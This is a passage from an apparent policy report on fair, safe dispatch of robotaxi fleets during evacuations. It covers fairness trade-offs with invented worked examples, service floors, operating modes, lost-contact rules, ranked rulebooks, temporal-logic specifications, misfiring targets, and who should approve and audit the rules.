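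A shortage also leaves the program less to optimise. In a hypothetical fleet of 300 cars with a 40-minute cycle, one car becomes free every eight seconds. A five-second batch then contains about one car at most and hundreds of riders, so the result depends almost entirely on the scores. One-minute batches would contain seven or eight cars, but each car would idle for about half a minute, or roughly 1% of the cycle. The dispatcher can avoid this idling by including cars that are about to finish a trip.

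The dispatcher can apply the three priority groups in stages. It first serves as many riders as it can from the first group, then as many as it can from the second without serving fewer from the first, and then does the same for the third. Among the assignments that achieve this, it chooses the one with the shortest pickups. A single score with a bonus for urgent riders can give the same result, but if the bonus is too small, the dispatcher may leave an endangered person without a car to save a few minutes of driving.

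### Learned dispatchers

A match also determines where the car will be half an hour later. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the Chinese ride-hailing company DiDi accounts for this with software that learns from experience how valuable it is to have a car in a given place at a given time. The software adds that value to the match's score, and an ordinary optimisation program then does the matching. *RideGym* (2026) reports that many research systems use the same approach. At DiDi the reliably measured gains were only about one percent, because the existing matching was already good.

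For RideSkill, Zhao and colleagues had a large language model write small scoring programs, each with a plain-language description that people can check. Another program blends them for each car according to current conditions and the company's objective. The language model does all its work beforehand, so it doesn't slow down live dispatch. In simulations based on New York trips, RideSkill beat the other methods tested and adapted to different fleet sizes, speeds and objectives without retraining.

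That flexibility would be useful in a disaster, but even a slow evening in New York follows ordinary travel patterns. A dispatcher that has learned to assign downtown a high value at 6 p.m. may send empty cars there while people are trying to leave. If learning adds only about a percent on ordinary days, an operator gives up little by replacing the learned values with measured cycle times in an emergency.

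### Two areas and ten cars

Suppose ten cars carry three riders each and have two hours. In each of two areas, 200 people are waiting, all in the same priority group. A cycle takes 20 minutes for the near area and 60 minutes for the far one. (All the numbers are invented.) An hour of one car's time moves nine people from the near area or three from the far area, so each person from the far area costs three from the near one. The fleet has 20 car-hours, which allow

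people from the near area + 3 × people from the far area = 180

The dispatcher could pursue one of three objectives, where u₁ and u₂ are the numbers of people it moves from the two areas:

- Maximum throughput: maximise u₁ + u₂.
- Maximin: maximise the smaller of u₁ and u₂.
- Alpha-fair welfare: maximise u₁^(1−α) ÷ (1−α) + u₂^(1−α) ÷ (1−α), or log u₁ + log u₂ when α = 1.

α measures how much the operator dislikes inequality. When α is zero, the third formula is the same as maximum throughput, and as α grows, the result approaches maximin. The formula can also weight each area to reflect the ethical reasons for serving some people first.

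Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define the price of fairness as the share of the greatest possible total that a fair allocation gives up:

price of fairness = (maximum total − fair total) ÷ maximum total

| Objective | Near area | Far area | Total moved | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum throughput (α = 0) | 180 | 0 | 180 | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 135 | 15 | 150 | 17% |
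| α = 1 | 90 | 30 | 120 | 33% |
| α = 2 (rounded) | 66 | 38 | 104 | 42% |
| Maximin | 45 | 45 | 90 | 50% |

Maximising throughput leaves the far area with nothing. *Reproducibility in the Control of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025), a review of fleet-control research, warns that commercial systems likewise favour trips that earn more in less time unless they explicitly account for equity.

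In the row for α = 1, each area gets the same number of car-hours, a simple rule that an operator could explain at a public meeting. Under maximin, each area gets the same number of rides, so serving the far area takes 15 of the 20 car-hours.

A loss of 33% or 50% is unusually high for two areas. Bertsimas and colleagues' *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off* (2012) calculates upper limits on the loss. If a fleet could move the same number of people from either area by serving it alone, the loss can't exceed about 9% with α = 1 or 11% under maximin. In the example, the fleet could move 180 people from one area but only 60 from the other. That threefold difference raises the limits to 33% and 51%, so the losses in the example are almost as large as they can be. *The tight bound for the price of fairness* (2024) gives exact limits for unequal cases like this one.

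The possible loss also grows with the number of areas. With twenty areas equally easy to serve, the loss is at most about 60% for α = 1 and 82% for maximin. These are worst cases, but they are a reason to make guarantees to a few large districts instead of to every block.

Another weakness of maximin is that it rates every plan as equally good when one area is too remote for the fleet to bring anyone out in time. If a trip to a third area takes three hours, the fleet can't bring anyone out of it in two, so the smallest number is zero under every plan. The operator should leave such an area out of the calculation and immediately ask the city to send other help.

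### Counting danger instead of people

If one area is more dangerous than the other, the number of people moved is a poor measure of what the fleet achieves. A better one is

danger averted per car-hour = people moved per car-hour × reduction in risk per person

The near area's score is nine times its risk reduction per person, and the far area's score is three times its own. The far area should therefore come first if a ride reduces a person's risk more than three times as much there as in the near area. Suppose a ride reduces a person's risk of death by 1 in 1,000 in the near area and 4 in 1,000 in the far area. Moving 180 people from the near area would prevent 0.18 deaths on average, while moving 60 from the far area would prevent 0.24.

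The drawback is that the best plan changes abruptly. All ten cars go to the near area at a ratio of 2.9 and to the far one at 3.1, but nobody can estimate the risk from a moving fire that precisely. Splitting the car-hours equally limits the damage from a wrong estimate. If the true ratio is 2 or 4, an equal split prevents 0.03 fewer deaths than the best plan, while sending every car to the wrong area prevents 0.06 fewer.

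If the road to the far area may close early, the operator can serve that area first without reducing throughput. All ten cars can bring out 30 people from the far area in the first hour, then 90 from the near area in the second. The total is 120, the same as if five cars had worked in each area for both hours.

### Service floors

A service floor guarantees an area a minimum amount of service. In the example, a floor of 30 people for the far area takes ten trips and ten car-hours. The other ten car-hours move 90 people from the near area, for a total of 120. Each guaranteed place reduces the total by two, because the car time needed to move one person from the far area could have moved three from the near area.

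A floor expressed as a number of people can take up much more of the fleet's time when roads jam. If the cycle for the far area doubles to two hours, a floor of 30 people occupies all ten cars for two hours, and nobody leaves the near area. With a floor of ten car-hours, the fleet would bring out 15 people from the far area and 90 from the near one. An operator should therefore guarantee car-hours and tell the public how many rides it expects those hours to provide.

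Cities might try to enforce floors by fining operators that miss them. Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) simulated this with data from Manhattan in *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*. A profit-seeking operator set fares and moved idle cars, and a regulator fined it when it served less than a target share of the travellers in a region. Those travellers included people who took public transport, so the operator couldn't meet the target just by deterring riders with high fares.

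Fines that a simulated regulator adjusted by region scored up to 15.6% better than fixed fines of the same average level. The score combines missed targets with the size of the fines, so this doesn't mean that 15.6% more people got rides. The improvement was greatest when the fleet had spare cars. At peak times, when nearly all the cars were busy, the shortfalls persisted, and the regulator learned to reduce the fines where the operator had too few cars to comply.

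A mass emergency resembles those peaks, so fining the operator is unlikely to get the missing rides delivered. The operator should build the floor into the dispatcher as a constraint and agree with the city beforehand on what happens when the fleet can't meet every floor at once.

Floors also give people a reason to cross boundaries. Mulay, Sen and Ziani (2024), in *On Rider Strategic Behavior in Ride-Sharing Platforms*, model riders who walk out of a crowded, expensive zone to order a car next door. The crowd clears sooner, but queues and fares can rise in the neighbouring zone. Each zone in their model has its own supply of cars, but when one fleet serves both areas, people who can walk may use up places the operator reserved for people who can't. The operator can reduce this by drawing boundaries along rivers or freeways and by counting each rider in the area where they first asked for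 a car.

### Waiting-time credits

Following the queue strictly within a priority group would send cars back and forth across the city. The dispatcher can take a nearby rider out of turn if it gives the people it passes over a credit that grows while they wait:

score = people moved per car-hour + credit per minute × minutes waited

In the example, a party in the near area starts with a score of 9 and one in the far area with 3. With a credit of 0.1 per minute of waiting, a far party that has waited an hour has the same score as a near party that has just arrived, so newcomers can't delay it indefinitely.

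The credit has no effect, however, if both crowds started waiting at the same time. Their scores rise together, so the near area stays six points ahead until everyone there has left, which takes more than two hours. An operator therefore needs credits to protect people already waiting from newcomers, and floors to protect a remote area from a large crowd elsewhere.

The dispatcher should also set a hard limit on how long it can pass over a rider. For instance, after 30 minutes the rider could get the next suitable car. Credits and limits should apply only within a priority group, because otherwise someone with a routine trip would eventually outrank someone in the path of a fire. If the first group never empties, people in the third may wait all night, and the operator has to tell them this.

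Some fairness settings work like a switch, although they look gradual. To even out drivers' incomes, Zhao and colleagues multiply each driver's scores by e^(−ρz), where z is how many standard deviations the driver's income is above the average, and ρ sets the strength of the correction. They describe this as a rule of thumb with no theoretical guarantee.

A robotaxi operator could apply the same correction to the share of people it has served in each area. With only two areas, the one with the larger share served has a z of 1 and the other has −1. If ρ is below about 0.55, the correction is too small to offset the near area's threefold advantage, and all 180 rides still go there. Above that, each car goes to whichever area is behind, and the fleet moves about 45 people from each. No value of ρ gives a result in between, so an operator should test its chosen value on simple cases like this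 one before relying on it.

### Limiting reassignment

A dispatcher that recalculates all assignments every few seconds can reassign cars just as often. If two cars are almost equally far from two riders, a small change in estimated traffic can swap their assignments, and another can swap them back. Each car may have to turn round, and both riders see their arrival times jump.

The dispatcher should swap two riders' cars only if this saves at least, say, three minutes in total and delays neither rider by more than two. It should swap each rider's car at most once, and the three-minute limit on diverting a car applies to swaps too. Diversions for riders in the first priority group need not save time.

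### Pooling

Pooling puts separate parties in one car. It increases throughput when

extra riders ÷ riders already aboard > extra minutes ÷ cycle time without them

Suppose a car carrying two people could pick up a third by adding six minutes to the trip. On a 60-minute cycle, this raises throughput by 36%, from 2 to 2.7 people an hour. On a 20-minute cycle, the gain is only 15%, and a ten-minute detour would eliminate it. Pooling is therefore most useful for remote areas, where it also reduces the throughput lost to fairness, because a fuller car uses less vehicle time per person on each long trip.

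The dispatcher should first pool people who share a pickup point or destination, since pooling them adds the least driving. If a rider has a deadline, it also has to check that the detour leaves enough time. An ordinary pooling program may accept a detour because the average passenger arrives sooner, even if it makes a dialysis patient miss the last treatment slot.

### Spreading departures

A fleet that sends every car out at once can jam the exit roads. Suppose 300 loaded cars need a road that can take ten a minute. If they all set off at once, the last one gets through after 30 minutes at best. If the queue blocks a junction and cuts the flow to seven a minute, it takes about 43 minutes. The dispatcher can instead release ten cars a minute, and riders can wait indoors, if it is safe, until their car is due to leave. In the assignment problem, this becomes a limit on how many trips may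 start towards each exit in each interval.

The dispatcher should divide cars among exits in proportion to how much traffic each exit can carry. In their evacuation simulation, Sevim and colleagues spread vehicles evenly across the exit points, which works if the exits have similar capacity. But if one exit can handle ten cars a minute and the other five, 300 cars split evenly take 30 minutes to get out. Sending 200 to the larger exit and 100 to the smaller takes 20.

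Empty cars can cause the same problem on the way in. If ten idle cars are all sent to meet the same four expected requests, six of them make a useless trip. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by moving idle cars one at a time and reducing the area's expected demand after each decision, so that after four cars are assigned, no expected demand remains to justify sending a fifth.

Rerouting can't make up for releasing too many cars. In *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated autonomous fleets on the road networks of Manhattan, Chicago and San Francisco. As many cars as there were points in the road network set off at the same moment, as they might after a stadium closes. With one of the best existing coordination methods, the average trip in Chicago took 17.3 times as long as on empty roads. Their own method, SPARE, which regularly rerouted the cars that had lost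 the most time, reduced this only to 17.1. At that rate, a trip that takes ten minutes on empty roads would take nearly three hours, and only a limit on departures could have helped much.

### Experiments on fair dispatch

Most published experiments find little or no loss of efficiency from making service fairer. *HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) tests a dispatcher that learns to reduce both waiting times and differences in waiting between passengers, using 1.07 million orders from Shenzhen and 214,000 from New York. It compares this dispatcher with a simple method that minimises the total wait in each round without looking ahead. The table also includes Hu and colleagues' results comparing SPARE with the existing coordination method. "Delay" means waiting time in the first two rows and average travel time relative to empty roads in the other rows.

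| Experiment | Change in average delay | Change in inequality between areas |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, Shenzhen | −5% | −13% |
| Jiang and colleagues, New York | −7% | −15% |
| Hu and colleagues, Manhattan | −18% | −45% |
| Hu and colleagues, Chicago | −1% | −8% |
| Hu and colleagues, San Francisco | −2% | −3% |

Both measures improved everywhere, but fairness may still lengthen waits. Jiang and colleagues' dispatcher, unlike the simple method, looks ahead, which could explain the shorter waits. They don't report results for their own system with the fairness term switched off, which would show how the term affects waits. A maximin version of the system had nearly the same average wait as the main one but reduced inequality between areas less, by 10% in Shenzhen.

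In Hu and colleagues' results for Manhattan, almost all of the improvement disappeared when the new routes ignored congestion, but it hardly changed when the program chose delayed cars at random instead of the most delayed. In Chicago, the random choice made trips 12% longer. Another method, which gave late cars priority at contested points without changing their routes, led to longer average delays and more inequality in Manhattan than the existing coordination method. Rerouting cars out of a jam can help everyone, whereas giving late cars priority mainly shifts the delay to other cars.

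There was also a trade-off between fairness and speed in Chicago. A method called PIBT had 8% less inequality between the areas where trips began than SPARE, but its trips took 12% longer relative to empty roads. In all three cities, inequality between areas grew as more cars used the roads. It depended more on where a trip began than on where it ended, which matters in an evacuation because people can often change their destination but not where they live.

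An experiment on buses comes closer to an evacuation. In *Strategizing Equitable Transit Evacuations*, Tang, Wang and Delle Monache trained a program to redirect buses in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its objective combines total waiting and travel time with a penalty that applies when the number of people still waiting in an area correlates with the area's official status as a disadvantaged community. The program outperformed rule-based and random plans on both speed and equity, but those are weak baselines, and the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect on speed.

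The formula also ignores the direction of the correlation, so clearing the disadvantaged areas first incurs the same penalty as clearing them last. An operator that wants to prioritise those areas should penalise only clearing them last.

These results are compatible with the large throughput losses in the two-area example. When a fleet has spare cars or is losing time in avoidable jams, better dispatch can help the worst-off area without reducing service to the others. Once every car is full and moving efficiently, an additional trip to the far area reduces service elsewhere. An operator should plan for losses closer to those in the example, though they may turn out to be smaller.

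### Neighbourhoods missing from the data

All these ride-hailing and fleet experiments base demand on records of past trips. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such records may reflect biased service. Kügler and colleagues multiply past taxi demand by 1.2 to allow for people who might switch from public transport, but a uniform increase doesn't change a neglected district's share of the total.

The same problem affects where an operator keeps its idle cars. Suppose 100 people in each of two districts need a ride, but half of those in the second district don't have the app, so the records show only 50 requests there. If the dispatcher positions 30 idle cars in proportion to past requests, the first district gets 20 and the second gets 10. Longer waits in the second district then discourage some of the people who do have the app from requesting rides, so next month's records understate the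 district's need even more.

A fairness formula can build in this kind of neglect. Jiang and colleagues allow an area a longer "fair" wait if it has historically had many passengers for each driver who prefers to work there. If one area had two passengers per driver and another had ten, a 4-minute wait in the first would count the same as a 20-minute wait in the second, other settings being equal. This may be a realistic target for a company that has to respect its drivers' preferences, but a robotaxi operator has no drivers and can't justify the longer wait on those grounds.

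More cautious forecasting helps only partly. *Robust Vehicle Rebalancing with Deep Uncertainty in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (2025) positions idle cars to allow for errors in demand estimates. But if the records show half the true need and the operator allows for errors of 20%, the district will still have too few cars. The allowance has to be large enough to cover the people missing from the data.

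For an emergency, the operator should therefore replace past requests with an estimate of how many people in each district have no other way to leave. It can start with census figures on households without cars, add people on the assistance registry, and correct the total with counts from marshals at pickup points. In the example, this estimate would put 15 cars in each district.

The operator also has to decide whether to give extra priority to districts that have been badly served before. *Fairness-aware Strategic Design of Station-based Electric Car-Sharing Systems* (2026) distinguishes horizontal equity, which spreads access evenly, from vertical equity, which gives more to disadvantaged people to compensate for what they lack. In an emergency, if the operator assigns cars by counting the people who have no other way out, poorer districts already get more cars, so a bonus for past neglect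 would partly count the same disadvantage twice. The bonus would make more sense where the operator knows that its count is still too low, for instance because the phone network has failed.

Research on shared transport has increasingly moved from measuring coverage to measuring the service people receive. An operator should do the same during an evacuation by comparing the number of people it has moved from each district with the number who needed to leave.

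## Writing the policy as a specification

A specification states the policy as conditions, limits and deadlines that software can follow and outsiders can compare with the fleet's records. If a company promises only to "put vulnerable riders first", programmers have to guess who counts as vulnerable, and a city can't check afterwards whether the company kept its promise. Writing a specification also exposes contradictory rules while there is still time to fix them. The thresholds and worked examples below are invented unless a source is named.

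### Operating modes

An operating mode is a named state of the fleet with its own rules. The operator should choose a mode for each area based on what the fleet needs to do there, not on the name of the event.

| Mode | Entry trigger | Who may declare it | What changes | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No other mode applies | Software | Ordinary fares, matching and service area | Any trigger below |
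| Restricted | A "restrict" threshold, or a stop order for part of the area | Software, duty manager or emergency official | No surge; priority groups; pickups within four minutes; fewer cars; closed streets removed from the service area | Half an hour of good readings, and every order has ended |
| Evacuation | An evacuation order, or a hazard expected within three hours | Duty manager, after confirmation from the city's emergency centre | Free rides out once officials order people to leave; priority groups and service floors; cars serve only the danger area, shelters and bus stops | The emergency centre ends it, or the operator's weather cut-off arrives |
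| Withdrawn | A "withdraw" threshold, or a stop order for the whole area | Duty manager or emergency official; software after five minutes without a decision | No new rides; no charge for trips cut short; no service area | Half an hour of good readings, then restricted mode with a quarter of the cars at a time |

If the emergency centre doesn't answer within ten minutes, the duty manager should be able to start evacuation mode on their own, because an official order can come too late, as it did in the Eaton Fire.

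Two rules in the table conflict during an evacuation. Standstill traffic in a place with few exits is one of the thresholds for withdrawal, but evacuation routes often jam. Software that followed both rules literally would abandon the evacuation while people were trying to get out. In evacuation mode, a standstill should therefore stop more cars from entering, but it should end the service only if the duty manager and the emergency centre jointly decide so.

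Modes can also overlap, for instance when police close three blocks inside an evacuation zone. Every closure and every cap on cars then applies, while fares and priorities follow evacuation mode.

### When a car loses contact

The dispatcher withdraws the fleet once 10% of its cars are out of contact, but the order reaches only the other 90%. The cars that are out of contact need instructions stored on board.

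Apollo Go's customer service staff blamed network abnormalities for the Wuhan outage, according to EVMagz. The Republic reports that some of the cars stopped in the middle lane of a ring road. Stopping immediately is a poor default on such a road, but a car that keeps driving without a connection can't learn about new closures. A reasonable compromise is to give the car a limited time to finish what it is doing before it stops. Each car would store the current mode, the closed areas with their end times, and a map of safe places to stop.

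| Situation | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Empty, out of contact for one minute | Parks at the nearest stored place; the dispatcher gives its waiting rider to another car |
| Rider aboard, up to ten minutes | Continues to the destination, avoiding every stored closure |
| Rider aboard, after ten minutes | Drives to the nearest safe place for the rider to get out |
| Rider aboard in an evacuation zone | Leaves the zone by a stored route first, however long that takes |
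| Unable to continue | Pulls out of the traffic lane if it can, unlocks the doors and shows the rider what to do |

Engineers call a stable stop after a failure a "minimal risk condition". California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) uses the term for heavy trucks that police divert onto roads outside their approved limits. A stop in a traffic lane can qualify as a minimal risk condition, so a fleet's specification has to state where the car should stop.

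This matters most for vehicles without a steering wheel. San Francisco's emergency crews have moved many stalled robotaxis using the driver's controls, and SFMTA warns that vehicles crews can only tow could do much more harm in a mass failure. Operators of these vehicles should keep fewer of them in any one district.

When the connection returns, hundreds of cars may send remote-assistance requests at once, so staff should handle them like any other backlog.

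### Ranking the rules

In an emergency a fleet often can't obey all its rules, so the specification must rank them. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky et al., 2019) describes how the company nuTonomy did this for its self-driving cars with a rulebook, which is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r gives an outcome x a violation score r(x), which is zero if the outcome fully complies and rises as the violation gets worse. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit, so that a car with good reason to speed does so only briefly.

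Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. A fleet's rulebook could look like this:

| Rank | Rule | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Don't leave a rider in immediate danger | Minutes in danger, added up over all riders |
| 1b | Don't obstruct emergency crews | Longest time that any crew is blocked |
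| 2 | Obey a valid stop order | Minutes that cars spend in the closed area after the deadline, added up |
| 3 | Serve the greatest need | Number of first-group riders whom help reaches too late, then the same for the second group |
| 4 | Meet the service floors | Car-hours missing from each district's guarantee |
| 5 | Move as many people as possible | People still waiting |

The top rules are hard limits in the sense that no gain on a lower rule can justify breaking them, but they can still conflict with each other. Censi and colleagues don't treat any outcome as forbidden, because sometimes every option is terrible and the car still has to take the least bad one. Ranking a rider's immediate danger above a stop order matches the narrow exception described earlier for a single car.

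Rules 1a and 1b are not ranked against each other. Rulebooks allow this, although nuTonomy's developers settled the order of such rules before a car drove. When the two rules conflict, a fleet operator could refer the case to a remote assistant who can see the scene. If nobody answers within 20 seconds, the car should clear the way for the crew with its rider still aboard, which usually serves both rules.

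### Strict ranking and weighted sums

The main alternative is a weighted sum, which gives every violation a number of points and adds them up. Suppose the policy deducts 100 points for each minute that a car blocks an ambulance and awards 5 for each completed ride. A 40-minute delay then loses 4,000 points, which 800 extra rides would offset. A large fleet could provide that many in an afternoon. Raising the penalty tenfold only raises the number of rides needed to 8,000. Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026), in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic*, add that suitable weights vary greatly between scenarios and are easy to misinterpret.

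If each rule is either kept or broken, the right weights give the same result as a strict ranking. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for self-driving software, weights each rule by 2^m, where m is the number of rules ranked below it. Four rules in strict order get weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule carries a larger penalty than breaking the other three together. But this score ignores the size of a violation, so blocking an ambulance for one minute carries the same penalty as blocking it for forty.

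Strict ranking has a serious fault of its own. Any car on the road has some chance of getting in an ambulance's way. Suppose 100 robotaxis can bring 300 people an hour out of a fire zone, but doing so delays emergency crews by an expected six seconds. Keeping the cars in the depot reduces that expected delay to zero, and rule 1b outranks need, so strict ranking keeps them there and leaves all 300 people behind.

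The repair is to ignore risks below a stated threshold, as proposed by Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*:

violation score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of one minute of expected delay per hour, both plans score zero on rule 1b. The dispatcher then compares them on need and sends the cars out. The threshold should apply only to planning. Once a car is blocking a crew, the full rule applies.

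The specification also has to define "risk". In Wongpiromsarn's main example, a car approaches people on a pavement. Slowing down gently would make a collision less severe but raise its probability from 0.1% to 1%, because some pedestrians would think the car was letting them cross. Slowing down therefore has a better worst case than keeping speed, but a worse average outcome. For ambulances, the average delay over hundreds of hours can stay low despite one 40-minute delay, so an operator should limit both the average and the longest plausible delay.

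Strict ranking also lets a tiny gain on a higher-ranked rule outweigh a large loss on a lower-ranked one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans scored on two ranked rules, where lower scores are better. The first plan scores 3.005 and 100, and the second scores 3.006 and 2. Strict ranking picks the first because it is 0.001 better on the top rule. A dispatcher that ranked urgent riders' waiting time first could likewise make a family wait 14 minutes longer to save a dialysis patient six seconds.

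Halder and colleagues' solution is to sort scores into bands and treat all scores in a band as equal. A lower-ranked rule may then lead to a choice at the worse end of a band, so the edges should fall where the consequences change, such as the time the clinic admits its last patient.

An operator can combine strict ranking and weights in one rulebook because, as Wongpiromsarn notes, a weighted sum amounts to giving rules equal rank. The operator could rank safety, need and throughput strictly, and use weights only within a level, for example to balance waiting time against driving distance.

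### One rule in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what must happen and when. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey, describes how researchers have used it to encode motorway rules from the German traffic code. The rule on stop orders could read:

G( order(z) → F[0,120] ( clear(z) U ended(z) ) )

Here G means "at every moment", F[0,120] means "at some moment in the next 120 seconds", and U means "until". The term order(z) is true when a valid stop order for zone z arrives, and ended(z) when that order ends. The term clear(z) is true while the dispatcher is sending no cars into the zone and has told every car inside to leave. In plain English, the dispatcher must close the zone within two minutes of any valid order and keep it closed until the order ends.

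A program can check this formula against the fleet's log. Writing the rule formally also makes it easier to notice a problem that is easy to miss in English. In standard temporal logic, "until" requires the order to end eventually, so the program needs an exception for logs that stop while an order is still in force, which would otherwise count as violations. Like the law, the formula doesn't limit how long cars take to drive out, so the operator should add a second rule that sets a limit, perhaps ten minutes, and requires a recorded reason for any car that takes longer.

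The choice of violation score can change which outcome looks better. Chang and colleagues point out that scoring the largest violation penalises a single extreme one, while adding violations up penalises many small ones. Suppose one car blocks a fire engine for ten minutes, or twelve cars each block a different engine for one minute. The single car is worse if we score the largest violation, but the twelve cars are worse if we add the violations up. Rule 1b uses the largest violation because a long delay can be fatal.

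Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on whether people can interpret such formulas. The operator should therefore publish a plain sentence beside each formula, and someone who wrote neither should check that the two match.

### Targets that misfire

Even a well-ranked set of rules fails if its target measures the wrong thing. Maximising completed trips favours short ones, so a remote district gets less service, as it did under maximum throughput. It also counts a family of four as one trip but four single riders as four. The operator should instead count each person once, when they reach safety, so that splitting a journey into two legs does not raise the count, and use service floors to protect the remote district.

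Minimising the average wait is also flawed, because a fleet can lower the average by cancelling the requests of riders who would wait longest. If nine riders wait five minutes and a tenth waits 95, the average is 14 minutes, but cancelling the tenth rider's request cuts it to five. To prevent this, the policy should count each rider's wait until they get a ride or staff confirm that they have other help. The operator should also report the longest waits in each district.

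A target of minimising stoppages rewards an operator for withdrawing early, because parked cars can't stall. The operator should therefore report stoppages alongside the number of people who asked for a ride and didn't get one, and compare the time of any withdrawal with the written triggers. It should also measure how long cars obstruct the road instead of counting stops, because a stuck car that creeps forward every 110 seconds would never meet a two-minute threshold for a stop.

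Regulators can choose poor measures too. California used to require companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, even when the driver took over as a precaution, so a company could lower its count by telling drivers to intervene less. The California DMV dropped the requirement in its 2026 rules because the reports gave no meaningful insight into safety. It now asks about failures that stop the system from driving reliably.

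*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) describes a newer California rule that penalises companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes. An operator that adopted the same limit as its internal target would have little reason to move a car sooner, so its own limit should be much shorter, perhaps five minutes.

### Who should approve the rules

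The operator knows best what its cars can do, but it has a commercial interest in what the policy says. A city knows its neighbourhoods and its evacuation plan, but may favour its own residents over those of the next town. A state can set one standard for everyone, though it acts slowly and knows less about each district.

Cities want a larger part in setting emergency policy. San Diego's council called for more safeguards on robotaxis in September 2026 (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). In its filing on the December blackout, SFMTA asked California to require operators to write emergency plans suited to their fleet size, consult the affected agencies and update the plans as they expand. SFMTA wants a mandate because, in its experience, companies cooperate best while they are waiting for a permit.

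Censi and colleagues would ideally have national regulation set the priorities, after public discussion. Under their method, a local authority can start from a base rulebook and rank rules that the base left unranked, or add a new rule at the very bottom. Neither change reverses a choice the base has already made, but inserting a rule higher up can. The state could therefore set the hard limits and priority groups, and let cities set details such as the size of each service floor. A city could also add a tie-breaker that favours its most crowded shelter, but it couldn't put its own residents ahead of somebody in greater danger.

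The operator would choose the technical thresholds and notify both authorities of changes. In California, driverless operators must already submit a passenger safety plan to the Public Utilities Commission and update it when their service expands, as CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposed decision from September, explains. Adding the emergency rules to that plan would be simpler than creating a new permit.

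Public consultation should focus on who goes first and how much speed to give up for remote districts. Residents can discuss a case like the family and the dialysis patient without seeing formulas. The consultation should include people who don't use the app.

### What riders see and what the operator records

In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (Tsipursky, 2026), Gleb Tsipursky argues for a plain-language "safety contract" with the public that would explain how the cars behave around emergency crews, blocked lanes and other predictable exceptions. For an emergency, the contract should also cover fares, priority groups and the conditions for withdrawal.

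During the event, riders need a shorter message, such as "You are in group 2. About 40 people are ahead of you, and a car will probably reach you in 50 minutes. If you can leave another way, go now."

The proposed CPUC decision would require more operators to publish the permitted locations, road types, hours, weather conditions and speeds for their cars. Tesla objected that these limits contain trade secrets, but families need to know them to plan. Operators would have one business day to report a DMV-approved change. But boundaries can change within minutes in an emergency, so the emergency centre's map of the service area has to update live.

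California already collects reports of system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to The Robot Report, and Highways News' *California strengthens driverless reporting detail requirements* describes trip-level reports of stoppages and citations. To check a priority rule, however, an auditor also needs to know whom the dispatcher passed over. For each match, the log should record the time, the mode, the version of the rules, the cars and riders considered, and the rule that decided between them. It should include each rider's priority group and deadline but no diagnosis.

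A log is of little use if the people affected can't see it. SFMTA complains that Waymo's confidentiality claims keep the city from learning how long the December stoppages lasted and where they happened. The permit should require the operator to give the city these details within a week of any stoppage, without riders' names or exact home addresses.

### Human discretion and fixed rules

Fixed rules work quickly and treat strangers alike, while discretion tends to favour people with connections. On 8 June 2025, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times, for 38 minutes in all, without getting an effective response. According to SFMTA, Waymo dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text, an option that residents stuck behind Waymo's cars did not have.

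But no list of rules covers everything. A hazard map may be an hour old, or a bridge may close without anyone entering the closure in the system, and a person who notices should be able to act. Halder and colleagues likewise suggest that a safety operator or an automated checker approve any manoeuvre that deliberately breaks a rule, and that without approval the car fall back on a safe manoeuvre.

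People can't review every match. A fleet of 300 cars with a 40-minute cycle makes 450 matches an hour, and a person who spends a minute on each can check only 60 an hour. The duty manager should therefore change the rules for an area, such as by closing a road or moving a whole street into the first group, and review individual cases only when a rider disputes their group or two top rules conflict.

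Tsipursky wants regulators to know exactly what remote staff can authorise, how the company logs their decisions and how quickly it can withdraw their authority. The same limits suit a duty manager's power to override rules. Each override should have a written reason and expire after 30 minutes unless somebody renews it. An override should never raise a fare, and it should move a named person up the queue only because of need. If managers keep overriding the same rule, the operator should rewrite it.

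### A specimen specification

This example assumes the mode and lost-contact tables above. An operator would have to adjust the numbers to its own fleet and city and test them before relying on them.

| Clause | Rule | Who can change it | What the log must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Modes | Set by area; closures and caps add up; withdrawn mode returns to normal only through restricted mode | Operator, with notice to city and state | Time, trigger and person for each change |
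| 2. Riders in danger | End no trip in a danger area; a person contacts any stranded rider within two minutes | State | Each stranded rider, and when help arrived |
| 3. Emergency crews | Clear the way at once; no block longer than five minutes; plan for at most one minute of expected delay an hour | State | Start, end and place of every block |
| 4. Stop orders | Close the zone within two minutes and keep it closed until the order ends | State | Times of the order, the instruction and each car's exit |
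| 5. Need | Serve the three priority groups in order; draw lots within a group, with one ticket per traveller | State, after public consultation | Each rider's group, deadline and waiting time |
| 6. Service floors | Give each district its guaranteed car-hours | City | Car-hours and people moved, by district |
| 7. Throughput | Move the most people per car-hour that clauses 2 to 6 allow | Operator | People who reached safety, and people who got no ride |
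| 8. Fares | No surge or paid priority outside normal mode; free rides out under an evacuation order | City and operator, by contract | Fare rule applied to each trip |
| 9. Lost contact | Follow the stored instructions; never stop in a traffic lane if the car can leave it | Operator, with state approval | Time out of contact and final position, stored in the car |
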